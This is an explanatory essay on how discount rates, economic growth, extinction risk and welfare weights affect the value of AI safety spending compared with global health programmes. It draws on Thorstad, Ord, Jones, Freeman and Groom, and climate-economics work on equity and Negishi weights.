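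A century with eight billion people alive throughout still contains 800 billion years of life, so removing a millionth of this century's risk is worth 800,000 years of life. Removing a trillionth is worth less than one year, and Thorstad observes that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. He also points out that high risk lets critics of longtermism discount the far future without a positive δ.

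He then tries more generous assumptions. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth. Even if the cut applied to every future century, with no growth in value, it would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

### The time of perils

Preventing extinction can be enormously valuable if the danger is temporary. Ord and others think that humanity is living through a *time of perils*, in which new technology makes extinction unusually likely, and that the risk will become very low if humanity survives it. Preventing extinction now would then protect a long future instead of a short one.

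Thorstad adds this to his model by letting the risk stay at r for N centuries and then drop permanently to a lower level. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The left-hand term can never exceed v, so any very large value has to come from the right-hand one. It shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity has to survive every dangerous century to reach safety. Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a 20% risk, in centuries of human life, include these:

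| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk never drops, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. The case for astronomical value therefore depends on a short dangerous period followed by very low risk.

Thorstad doubts that either is likely. Even if humanity becomes wiser and more united, as some hope, the change would fall well short of what the argument requires. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as much reason to reduce the risk as either of those governments has now.

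Thorstad thinks the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a better argument. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should put more resources into safety. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry pessimists come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer the others to pay.

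Settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters. Ord puts the risk from those at one in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of his total of one in six. A colony on Mars would probably not stop an AI system able to take control of the Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. This is the most important omission for AI safety spending, because the money is meant to buy a successful transition to advanced AI. The argument came up in replies to *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 essay which predicts that old dangers will linger and inventions will keep creating new ones. The essay assumes a lasting hazard of one in 10,000 a year and calculates an expected future of about 8,200 years. One reply was that well-designed AI systems could enforce treaties and would vastly outnumber any rogue system. Another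 commenter thought that hostile AI might still add a risk of 1 to 5% per century. If so, even the top row of the table is too optimistic.

The same author counts about 93 descendants for each life saved today and takes this as a reason to favour health programmes. But if the multiplier applies to a child saved from malaria, it also applies to everybody saved from extinction, so it cancels out of the comparison.

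### Three disputed calculations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises the large numbers that longtermists use. He first criticises a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be 10^16 lives, so Bostrom concluded that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives.

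Thorstad objects that this treats a billion years of separate dangers as a single risk. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, extinction risk would have to average less than two in a million per century. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. People today also have little control over the risks of distant centuries.

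In the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied that a grant doesn't have to cause the later fall in risk; there only has to be some chance that the fall will happen. The nautilus and its relatives have lasted about 500 million years, so extinction risks that low do occur in nature. He suggested that a chance of one in a million would be enough for Bostrom's argument, though his own guess was much higher. The chance would need to be higher, because at one in a million, Bostrom's 100 million lives shrink to about 100.

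The second alleged mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the total risk from all causes is 20% in every century. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. His benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100.

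These figures depend heavily on the 20%. With a total risk of 1% per century, the first correction leaves the original estimate almost unchanged. Ord thinks permanently high risk is the more contentious assumption, and notes that even a one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would make a million years an underestimate. But he accepts that persistent danger would reduce the value of prevention from "overwhelming" to "large", and says he made much the same point in his book *The Precipice*. The correction also applies to AI, because a safety grant is worth less if the people it saves from an AI catastrophe will probably die in an engineered pandemic.

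Thorstad's third complaint is that longtermists ask how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, when birth rates suggest that far fewer will be born. He cites one projection that 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. Ord would add population collapse as a scenario but doubts that it would change the expected value much, since most of that value comes from the scenarios with the largest populations. He suggests that it may be better to criticize relying on expected values that depend so heavily on unlikely outcomes.

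### How probable lasting safety has to be

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects that Thorstad needs to show much more than that the time of perils is unproven. The table supports this objection. Suppose a funder is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. That 1% chance alone adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value of the cut in risk, 16 times what the same cut is worth under constant risk. The chance of lasting safety would account for most of the cut's value unless the funder put it below about one in 1,600.

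Thorstad answered in a 2025 essay, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that lasting safety requires the risk to be high now, to fall soon by a factor of 10,000 or more, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no reason to start at 1%. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, he argues, such as one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He also warns that longtermists use small probabilities to answer many objections, and that each use makes the final number smaller.

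Yetter-Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that lasting safety is much more credible than the carols. His logic is right, since calling a hypothesis "inconclusive" doesn't make its probability negligible, but somebody still has to argue for the probability, as Thorstad says.

There is a reasonable argument that the danger of extinction from AI will be limited to a short period. Matthew Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers that belong to a transition. Advanced AI may kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive its arrival, much of the danger may be over. Superintelligent AI may also turn out to be impossible, in which case that danger never existed. Either way, it is a mistake to count the same AI risk again every century. This argument doesn't show that risks from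 other sources will also fall, which would take something more, such as AI systems that reliably prevent other catastrophes. Rendall gives a 5 or 10% chance to some development that secures humanity's long-term survival, and says that this is only his subjective judgement.

He also shows that a constant hazard can give implausible results over long periods. Stern's 0.1% a year implies that humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks 0.1% is at least ten times too high. A funder who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should average the two survival chances, not the two rates. Over 100 years, the average is equivalent to a hazard of 0.054% a year. Over 10,000 years, it gives humanity about an 18% chance of survival, equivalent to only 0.017% a year, because if humanity lasts that long, the lower rate was almost certainly correct.

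The funder should model the AI risk as an outcome and use a range of values for the remaining hazard. If later generations count, the funder should also state the probability of lasting safety as a separate number, so that others can challenge it. If only people now alive count, these choices matter little, because a background hazard of 0.1% a year takes about 2% off the next 40 years of life, whether the funder pays for safety research or bednets.

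## Adjusting for economic growth

If people in 2126 are much richer than people today, an extra $100 will do less for them. A funder therefore has reason to discount later money, but not later lives, even if they set δ at zero and expect humanity to survive. An analyst who confuses the two can undervalue AI safety work by a factor of 20.

### Deriving the formula

Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c dollars' worth of goods and services in a year, and let u'(c) be the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. If η is constant, u'(c) is proportional to 1/c^η.

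Now compare a dollar for someone who consumes c₀ today with a dollar for someone who consumes c_t in t years. Today's dollar adds u'(c₀). The later dollar adds u'(c_t), which the funder multiplies by exp(−δt) for pure time preference. As a fraction of today's dollar, the later one therefore counts for

exp(−δt) × u'(c_t)/u'(c₀) = exp(−δt) × (c₀/c_t)^η

If consumption grows at a rate g, then c_t is c₀ × exp(gt), so the last factor equals exp(−ηgt). Putting the two factors together gives

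exp(−δt) × exp(−ηgt) = exp(−(δ + ηg)t)

The value of a later dollar falls at a rate of r = δ + ηg a year, where δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years. Even without pure time preference, an extra dollar is then worth half as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

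The formula is exact when growth compounds continuously, though dividing by (1 + r)^t gives almost the same answer at ordinary rates. The formula works only for gains and losses that are small compared with a person's income. If people become poorer, the growth term changes sign, and a later dollar can count for more than a dollar today.

### The growth term in the Stern–Nordhaus dispute

Stern's values give a discount rate of 1.4%. In Nordhaus's climate model at the time, δ was 1.5% and η was 2, which gives a rate of 5.5% if growth is 2% a year. The table applies both sets of values, and two mixtures of them, to $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now.

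| Values | δ | η | g | r | Present value of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η and g | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.70 |

Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points, and the growth term accounts for 2.7 of them. Switching to Nordhaus's δ alone cuts Stern's present value to about a quarter, while switching to his growth term alone cuts it to about a fourteenth. Philosophers have written far more about δ than about the growth term, though δ accounts for only about a third of the difference in rates.

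What remains is part forecast and part value judgement. Economists can check forecasts of g against later data. They can look for evidence about η in people's behaviour, but a decision-maker who uses η to compare rich and poor generations is also making a judgement about fairness.

The table also assumes a fixed $1,000 of damage, but a lot of damage grows with the economy. A flood does more expensive damage in a richer city. If the damage stays at 1% of income, it grows at rate g, and the effective discount rate falls to δ + (η − 1)g. When η is 1, growth doesn't affect this rate, because losing 1% of income is equally bad at every income. With Stern's values, losing 1% of income a century from now is then about 90% as bad as losing it today. With Nordhaus's 2007 values, it is about 3% as bad.

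### If AI speeds up growth

Some economists take seriously the idea that advanced AI could raise growth to 10% a year. With η at 1.5, the growth term would then be 15% a year. After ten years people would be 2.7 times as rich as now, and an extra dollar would be worth as much to them as 22 cents is to people today. After 30 years they would be 20 times as rich, and an extra dollar would be worth about as much as one cent today.

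A funder who expected this would give almost no weight to later gains in money. People who are poor today might be among the poorest who will live from now on, which is a strong reason to help them soon. A foundation that saved its endowment for cash transfers in 2056 would need to grow it to 90 times its current size to do as much good as giving the money away now.

But the c_t in the derivation is the consumption of the person who receives the dollar, and average growth may not predict it well. Suppose the gains from AI go mostly to people who own data centres, while a farmer's income in Malawi rises by 1% a year. The growth term for her is only 1.5%, so an extra dollar for her in 30 years is worth 64% as much as one today. Freeman and Groom recommend handling such differences with welfare weights that change over time, while keeping a single discount rate for everyone.

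As with uncertainty about the extinction hazard, a funder who is uncertain about growth should average the value of the later dollar across the possible growth rates, not average the rates themselves. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year for the next 30 years, with η at 1.5 and δ at zero. An extra dollar in 30 years is worth one cent in the first case and 64 cents in the second, for an average of 32 cents. Using the average growth rate of 5.5% would give only 8 cents. The 32-cent average corresponds to a discount rate of about 3.8% a year, despite a 50% chance that the right rate will turn out to be 15%.

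The same reasoning supports lower discount rates for later periods. Freeman and Groom fitted models of growth to British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations gave little reason for the rate to fall over time, but the possibility of long periods of slow growth lowered the risk-free rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century.

Bond yields are a rough test of whether investors expect an AI boom. With Freeman and Groom's preferred values of 0.5% for δ and 1.25 for η, growth of 10% would imply a discount rate of 13%. In June 2026, the British government's inflation-linked bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% for periods of 10 to 40 years. Freeman and Groom treat a large gap between bond yields and the formula's discount rate as a reason to reconsider the growth forecast.

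These yields are hard to reconcile with a confident expectation of 10% growth, but they are consistent with a fair chance of it. If investors gave it a 20% probability and otherwise expected a rate of 2%, the 30-year yield would rise to only about 2.7%. Bond prices also depend on many other things, including how much people want to save for bad times. A funder can reasonably use ordinary growth as the main case and a boom as an alternative.

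### Why growth does not discount lives

Suppose someone would pay m dollars to lower her risk of dying at the start of this year by a small probability p. If being dead counts as zero, she gains p × u(c) in expected wellbeing and gives up m × u'(c). At the most she would pay, the two are equal, so the money value of a year of her life is

m/p = u(c)/u'(c)

This value rises as people get richer, mainly because an extra dollar matters less to them and they give it up more readily. In t years, it will be u(c_t)/u'(c_t). To find its present value, the analyst multiplies it by the worth of a later dollar, which the derivation above put at exp(−δt) × u'(c_t)/u'(c₀):

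exp(−δt) × u'(c_t)/u'(c₀) × u(c_t)/u'(c_t) = exp(−δt) × u(c_t)/u'(c₀)

The two u'(c_t) terms cancel, which removes the growth term. This leaves the discounted wellbeing of the later year, exp(−δt)u(c_t), which the analyst divides by u'(c₀) to convert into today's dollars. The growth term also cancels for a whole life, since the value of a life is a sum of such years.

Suppose a woman consumes $50,000 a year and a year of her life is worth $150,000. Let η be 1, δ zero and growth 2%. In 50 years, someone in her position will consume about $136,000, and a year of that person's life will be worth about $544,000. Discounting by the growth term reduces that to $200,000. This is still more than $150,000 because a richer life is somewhat better in this model. A funder who thinks lives should count equally however rich people are can ignore that difference and use $150,000.

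Holding the money value of a life fixed while discounting at the full rate is a mistake, and would value the later year at only $55,000. An analyst can easily make this mistake by combining an official VSL with an official discount rate.

Rapid growth makes the result much worse. Suppose a safety programme would prevent a death 20 years from now, with a VSL of $10 million, δ at 0.5%, η at 1.5 and growth of 10%. If the analyst discounts at the full rate of 15.5% and holds the VSL fixed, preventing that death is worth about $450,000 today. The correct figure is at least $9 million, so the analyst would be valuing the person's life at about a twentieth of what it should be because that person would have been rich.

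An analyst might make the opposite mistake by raising the value of life as incomes grow while also leaving the growth term out of the discount rate. In the earlier example, she would value the later year at $544,000, which is 2.7 times the correct figure.

British guidance has used one correct method and may be moving to another. Until this year, the Treasury discounted health at 1.5%, a rate that leaves out the growth term. Freeman and Groom accept that this is not strictly wrong, but they would rather convert health into money in each year and then apply the ordinary rate, so that every department uses the same method. They note that the two methods give nearly the same result if the money value of health rises by about 2% a year.

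That condition is essential. At their standard rate of 3%, a year of healthy life 30 years from now counts for 75% as much as one today if its price rises by 2% a year, but only 41% if the price stays fixed. Freeman and Groom would accept a 2% annual rise as a default and want better estimates of how much more people will pay for health as they get richer. For growth to cancel exactly, with every life-year counting equally, the price has to rise at ηg, which is about 1.9% a year with their values for η and growth.

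### How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

Growth may not reduce the value of a life, but faster growth could still be worth some risk. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) considers a scenario in which advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. It calculates the largest chance worth accepting. Jones summarises the paper in his later work on safety spending.

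The acceptable risk depends mostly on η. It is up to 33% if η is 1, but 2% or less if η is 2 or 3. When η is 1, each tenfold rise in consumption adds as much wellbeing as the one before, so there is always more to gain. When η is 2, the first tenfold rise adds nine-tenths of all the wellbeing that extra consumption could ever provide. People who are already comfortable then have little reason to risk their lives to consume more, and Jones concludes that they need more years to enjoy what they have.

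AI might also extend people's lives. If faster growth also brought cures for diseases such as cancer and halved death rates, Jones finds that even people with an η of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumer goods do. If someone expects to live another 40 years, and AI would give her 60 equally good years instead, she breaks even at a one-in-three chance of immediate death.

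Jones treats a death from cancer and a death from AI as the same kind of loss, so only the total risk matters. That makes sense for someone thinking about her own survival. Anyone who values later generations also has to consider that cancer, unlike extinction, leaves other people alive to have children. The 25% also depends on the assumption that the cures can't be had without the risk.

The rate of pure time preference plays no part in Jones's main model. Ord, in *Robust longterm comparisons*, explains why, and shows that this holds much more widely. Let W be the value of the whole future without advanced AI, which is the sum over all years of

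(discount factor) × (population) × (average wellbeing)

Suppose that AI would multiply average wellbeing by k in every year, leaving the other two factors as they were. The future would then be worth kW. If humanity survives the arrival of AI with probability S, and extinction counts as zero, developing AI is worth SkW. It beats the alternative when

SkW > W, or S > 1/k

The value of the future, W, cancels, so the acceptable risk doesn't depend on how quickly the discount factor falls or whether the population grows. It also doesn't depend on the pattern of later extinction risk, provided that developing AI leaves that pattern unchanged. Someone with a δ of 3% and someone with a δ of zero should therefore accept the same risk.

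Under this rule, a limit of 33% means that AI would make life about one and a half times as good, and a limit of 2% means that it would make life only 2% better. Ord admits the disconcerting implication that if a technology made life ten times as good, a 90% chance of extinction would be worth accepting. He replies that a risk can be worth accepting for some benefit and still be a bad choice if the same benefit is available at lower risk. Most people who worry about AI want developers to go more slowly and carefully, not to abandon AI forever.

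In a comment on Ord's essay, one reader objected that most of the danger comes from AI systems or bad human groups taking control, not from extinction. The reader suggested that the analysis might survive if such an outcome multiplied the value of the future by some constant. The analysis does survive in that case. If a takeover left the future worth a fifth of W, the acceptable risk would change, but W would still cancel.

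The cancellation fails when the gains and losses fall in different periods. It is already inexact for faster growth, because the gains build up over decades and a higher δ gives less weight to the years in which they are largest. Delay is a clearer case, as Ord points out. Suppose that AI would double the value of every later year and that δ is 1%. The future with AI is then worth about 100 years at the doubled level, and postponing AI by one year loses half the value of one such year. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. If δ is 0.1%, the future is worth about 1,000 such years, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than about 0.05 percentage points.

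A funder choosing between AI safety and bednets faces a problem more like the delay, because bednets help people in the next few years and don't multiply the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. So Ord's result can settle some arguments about whether to build advanced AI at all, but if the funder counts later generations, δ still affects how much safety is worth compared with bednets.

### The British review of 2026

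Freeman and Groom's review offers the most recent official test of these ideas, and it changes every part of the formula except δ. They lower the growth forecast from 2% to 1.5%, since the old figure was the average for 1949 to 1999 and growth has been slower since. They raise η from 1 to 1.25. They then subtract 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of a severe economic collapse makes saving more valuable:

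0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

After comparing this with bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance, they round it up to 2%. This rate is for benefits that are certain. For ordinary projects they add a risk premium of 1%. A new railway, for example, earns most when the economy is doing well, which is when people least need the extra money, so its benefits are worth less than benefits with the same average value that don't rise and fall with the economy.

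Some projects have the opposite pattern, bringing most of their benefits when the economy is in deep trouble. Freeman and Groom call such projects *social insurance* when they protect the whole of society against severe dangers. Their examples are preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects they use a premium of −0.5% instead of 1%.

| Years from now | Standard projects | Social insurance projects |
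|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Beyond 125 | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row. A benefit 30 years from now is worth 41% of its face value at the standard rate and 64% at the social insurance rate. For a benefit a century from now, the figures are about 8% and 34%.

Freeman and Groom recommend that analysts stop using a standard rate for horizons beyond 125 years and instead estimate directly how a project would change people's welfare. Small errors in the rate compound over such periods, and an error of half a percentage point changes the present value of a benefit in 200 years by a factor of about 2.7. They recommend the same approach for "transformational" projects, which may be large enough to alter the growth rate.

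A national programme to reduce extinction risk from AI seems to need this kind of analysis, because much of its value may lie more than 125 years away and AI could change growth more than any railway. For projects that affect later generations, Freeman and Groom also want analysts to report the undiscounted benefits in each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

The Treasury has adopted the main recommendation. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September that the standard rate would fall from 3.5% to 3%. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years. Officials updated HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) on Budget day, 28 October, to reflect the new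 approach to discounting.

The 3% rate is therefore current policy. An analyst who wants to use 1.5% for an AI safety programme should first check that ministers accepted that part of the review. Freeman and Groom meant the 1.5% rate to be an exception, and would require a department to persuade the Treasury each time.

### Disasters that leave survivors

The insurance argument follows from the derivation of the discount rate. Suppose that in 30 years an AI-assisted cyberattack destroys power grids and banking systems and halves people's consumption from today's level. With η at 1.25, an extra dollar would then do 2.4 times as much good as it does now. After applying pure time preference of 0.5% a year, $1 of help to the survivors would count as much as about $2.05 of help today. The funder still has to multiply by the probability of the attack, but should not discount the help as if it were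 going to people richer than us.

This is about three times the value at the 1.5% rate. That rate covers many kinds of crisis, including milder ones, so it will be too high for a programme that pays off only in a collapse. A funder who can describe the disaster in some detail should estimate how poor the survivors would be and value the help directly.

Many proposals related to AI would help in such a disaster, including backup systems for hospitals, food reserves, and stocks of protective equipment against a pathogen designed with the help of AI. They would deliver almost nothing in a normal year and would be most useful to people who had just lost much of their income, so Freeman and Groom's reasoning fits them well.

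This adjustment doesn't fit extinction, because a dollar that arrives after everyone has died is worth nothing. Treating extinction as the extreme case of becoming poorer, with consumption falling to zero, would give the opposite result. If consumption fell by 99%, an extra dollar would be worth 316 times as much as it is now, and if it fell by 99.99%, 100,000 times as much. The figure grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even the least effective safety grant would appear to be worth more than any other use of money.

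Preventing extinction does good only if people go on living, and those people may be very rich. If they are, any extra dollar they gain from AI safety work would count for little. But their lives should be discounted only by δ, because the effects of growth cancel out. A funder should therefore value preventing an AI catastrophe by the lives it saves, without applying the standard rate's growth term or the insurance discount.

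A programme against engineered pandemics might both slightly lower the chance of extinction and make a smaller outbreak less damaging. The funder can add the two benefits, giving extra weight to money that survivors would receive, because they would be poorer. That extra weight should not apply to the lives saved during the outbreak. Multiplying an unchanged VSL of $10 million by 2.4 because the survivors were poor would overvalue those lives, just as discounting at the full rate undervalues lives in a rich future.

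## Weighting money by income and valuing lives in rich and poor countries

If growth continues at 2% a year, the average American in 2126 will consume about seven times as much as the average American today. But many people alive now consume far less than a seventh of what the average American does. The same η that discounts gains to later Americans also gives more weight to gains to these poorer people.

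Suppose the average American consumes $50,000 worth of goods and services a year and a farmer in a very poor country consumes $1,000 worth. With the American as the reference person, the welfare weight on the farmer's money is

(50,000/1,000)^η = 50^η

The table compares an extra dollar for this farmer with an extra dollar for an American in 2126, with δ set to zero. Both values are in dollars to the average American today.

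| η | Extra dollar for an American in 2126 | Extra dollar for the farmer today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 | 14 cents | $50 |
| 1.25 | 8 cents | $133 |
| 1.5 | 5 cents | $354 |
| 2 | 2 cents | $2,500 |

Raising η from 1 to 2 divides the value of the later American's dollar by about seven and multiplies the value of the farmer's by 50. An American now is 50 times as rich as the farmer, and at 2% growth, Americans will be 50 times as rich as they are now in about 196 years. So an economist who uses an η of 2 to conclude that an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to Americans in 2222 should also conclude that it is worth 2,500 times as much to the farmer as to an American now. Using a high η over time but no weights between countries gives less value to future people's dollars because they will be richer, while ignoring that people in other countries are poorer.

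When the income gap is this wide, small differences in η produce large differences in the weights. Freeman and Groom consider values from 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain. That range gives weights between 2 and 2.8 for someone with half the reference income, but between 50 and 354 for the farmer. A funder who applies British values of η in Malawi is extrapolating a long way and should try several values.

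The weight is exact only for small gains, so it overstates the benefit of a large cash transfer. If a transfer doubles the farmer's consumption for a year, it does about 69% as much good as the weight implies when η is 1, and half as much when η is 2.

The other correction is for prices, which are usually lower in poor countries. Suppose a dollar exchanged for local currency buys the farmer what $2.50 would buy in the United States. Her $1,000 worth of consumption then costs $400 at market exchange rates. A donated dollar gives her $2.50 worth of goods, so its value at an η of 2 is 2.5 × 2,500, or $6,250. An analyst who compared $400 with $50,000 would get 125², or $15,625. This shortcut gives the correct answer when η is 1 but overstates the dollar's value when η is higher.

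### Equity weighting in climate economics

Climate economists call welfare weights *equity weights* when they apply them to damage in different countries. In *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007) used a model of 16 world regions. They multiplied the damage in each region and year by (C/c)^η, where C is what the average American consumed in 2000 and c is consumption per person in that region and year. With η at 1 and δ at zero, the weights raised the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon to roughly 10 to 15 times the unweighted figure.

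Weighting can strengthen or weaken the case for cutting emissions. In their model, with a δ of 3% and without weights, extra emissions would bring a small net benefit in all five economic scenarios. The weights turned this benefit into a loss in one scenario, reduced it in another, and increased it in the other three.

The weight (C/c)^η already includes the growth adjustment, because c is consumption in the year of the damage. Suppose the farmer's consumption grows by 1% a year and η is 1. In 30 years she will consume about $1,350 a year, so an extra dollar for her then will be worth $37 to today's average American. Discounting the $37 again for the farmer's growth would give $27 and count the same growth twice. Anthoff and colleagues found a related mistake in earlier estimates by Tol, who converted damage into money for the world's average person but then discounted it at each region's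 own rate. The error changed the results by a factor of about two.

The estimates in the 2007 paper differ by a factor of about 100 depending on which region's income serves as the reference. The choice of reference person doesn't affect which policies pass a cost-benefit test, provided the analyst converts costs in the same way as benefits. If the American is the reference person, a $1 loss counts as $50 for the farmer and $1 for the American. If the farmer is the reference person, the same losses count as $1 and 2 cents, so the farmer's loss still counts 50 times as much. It is a mistake to compare a weighted benefit with an unweighted cost that uses a different reference person.

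Average incomes also conceal how poor the poorest people are. Suppose half the people in a district consume $500 worth a year and half consume $1,500, and a programme gives everyone an extra dollar. When η is 1, the correct average weight is a third higher than the weight at the average income of $1,000. When η is 2, it is 2.2 times the weight at the average income. A funder who knows that a programme reaches the poorer half should use that half's income.

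### Negishi weights

Many regional climate models have used *Negishi weights*, which cancel the effect of income differences between countries so that an extra dollar counts the same wherever it goes. The modeller runs the model without trade or transfers between regions, calculates how much an extra dollar adds to wellbeing in each region, and weights that region's wellbeing by the inverse of the amount. If η is 1, an extra dollar adds 50 times as much to the farmer's wellbeing as to the American's, so the American's wellbeing gets 50 times the farmer's weight. If η is 2, it gets 2,500 times the weight.

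The modellers used these weights for practical reasons. Without them, a model that maximises total wellbeing and lets capital move between regions would transfer income from rich to poor until incomes were equal. In *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, Stanton (2010) quotes one group of modellers who feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". The weights also produce a single carbon price for the whole world, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

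Stanton accuses the modellers of "trying to have it both ways". They accept that an extra dollar does less for richer people when they compare generations, then remove that effect when they compare countries. She argues that if they wanted to ignore income differences, they could do so consistently by adding up money and leaving out the growth term as well. Otherwise they could publish results with and without the weights, to show readers how much the weights matter.

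Modellers can rule out transfers and still weight everybody's wellbeing equally, as Lang (2025) did in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, using Nordhaus's regional climate model, RICE. The best worldwide carbon price for 2025 was about 15% higher than with Negishi weights, which give rich people's wellbeing more weight. When rich countries could have higher carbon prices than poor ones, total emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Africa accounts for most of the rise in the worldwide price because, in the model, it has the highest damage from extra emissions and the fastest population growth.

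A 15% increase is much smaller than the 10- to 15-fold increase that Anthoff and colleagues found. One reason is that poor people also pay a worldwide carbon price, so equal weighting gives more weight to their costs as well as their benefits. A donor choosing between two grants gives up the same money either way, so the weights affect only the benefits.

The best argument for Negishi weights, which make a dollar count equally everywhere, is that climate policy shouldn't have to solve global poverty too. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi* that the two problems can't be fully separated. Climate change and climate policy both redistribute income, and different views about who has a right to pollute, or to be free of pollution, justify different weights. The argument is even weaker for a funder choosing between AI safety and poverty relief, because Negishi weights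 would remove one of the main reasons to choose poverty relief.

### Whether η has to be the same in both comparisons

If η measures only how quickly extra money loses its value, it should be the same over time and between countries. An extra dollar does as much for someone who consumes $1,000 a year in 2026 as for an identical person who consumes the same amount in 2126. But economists also use η to express how much a society objects to inequality, and Anthoff and colleagues see no logical reason why its value over time must match its value between countries.

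Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, used separate values for aversion to inequality over time and aversion to inequality between regions. From an American point of view, this raised the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of emissions, by a factor of about 2.5, a smaller increase than earlier studies had found.

Using separate values of η is coherent, but anyone who does so should explain why they differ. A government might say that its voters care less about inequality abroad, and its small aid budget would support that. But whom voters care about doesn't change how much a dollar helps the farmer. It is clearer to use one η for the effect of money and a separate multiplier for any preference for fellow citizens.

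### Official welfare weights in Britain and the United States

British guidance set η at 1 for discounting and 1.3 for welfare weights when Freeman and Groom reviewed it, and they advised using 1.25 for both. An extra pound would then count 2.4 times as much for someone with half the reference income as for someone with the reference income, compared with 2.5 times at 1.3. They describe this as giving more weight to the poorer person's wellbeing, but the multiplier applies to that person's money.

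The larger problem is that officials use the weights inconsistently. Freeman and Groom want departments to apply them routinely. They also want the Treasury to consider carefully whether the reference person should have mean or median consumption. The mean is normally higher, so using it would raise every weight by the same proportion.

The US government briefly encouraged something similar in Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. A version issued in November 2023 allowed agencies to weight both by income, with η at 1.4. That value gives a weight of 2.6 at half the reference income and about 239 for the farmer. Agencies still had to publish unweighted figures (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). They could treat the weighted figures as their main result unless the weighted ones were less informative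 about people's welfare.

An agency that chose to use weights had to apply them to all costs and benefits. According to the 2024 article *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*, using them would have raised the social cost of carbon eightfold, because so much of the damage falls on poor people abroad.

The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an executive order from January 2025, directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. The office did so in February, less than a year after the new guidance began to apply to proposed rules. The figure of 1.4 is therefore no longer US policy, but the change of government isn't evidence about how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises.

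Governments are also inconsistent if they weight some policies by income and not others. Anthoff and Tol (2007) pointed out in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* that Britain and the European Commission were using equity weights for climate damage but not for other policies. As a result, an illness in Europe counted for less if climate change caused it than if air pollution did. A government that applied income weights to its aid budget but not to its AI safety programme would create a similar inconsistency.

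### What a VSL means in a poor country

Anthoff and colleagues set the VSL at 200 times yearly income per person. If income equals consumption in the example, this gives the usual $10 million for the American and $200,000 for the farmer. Without weights, the deaths of 50 farmers count as no worse than the death of one American.

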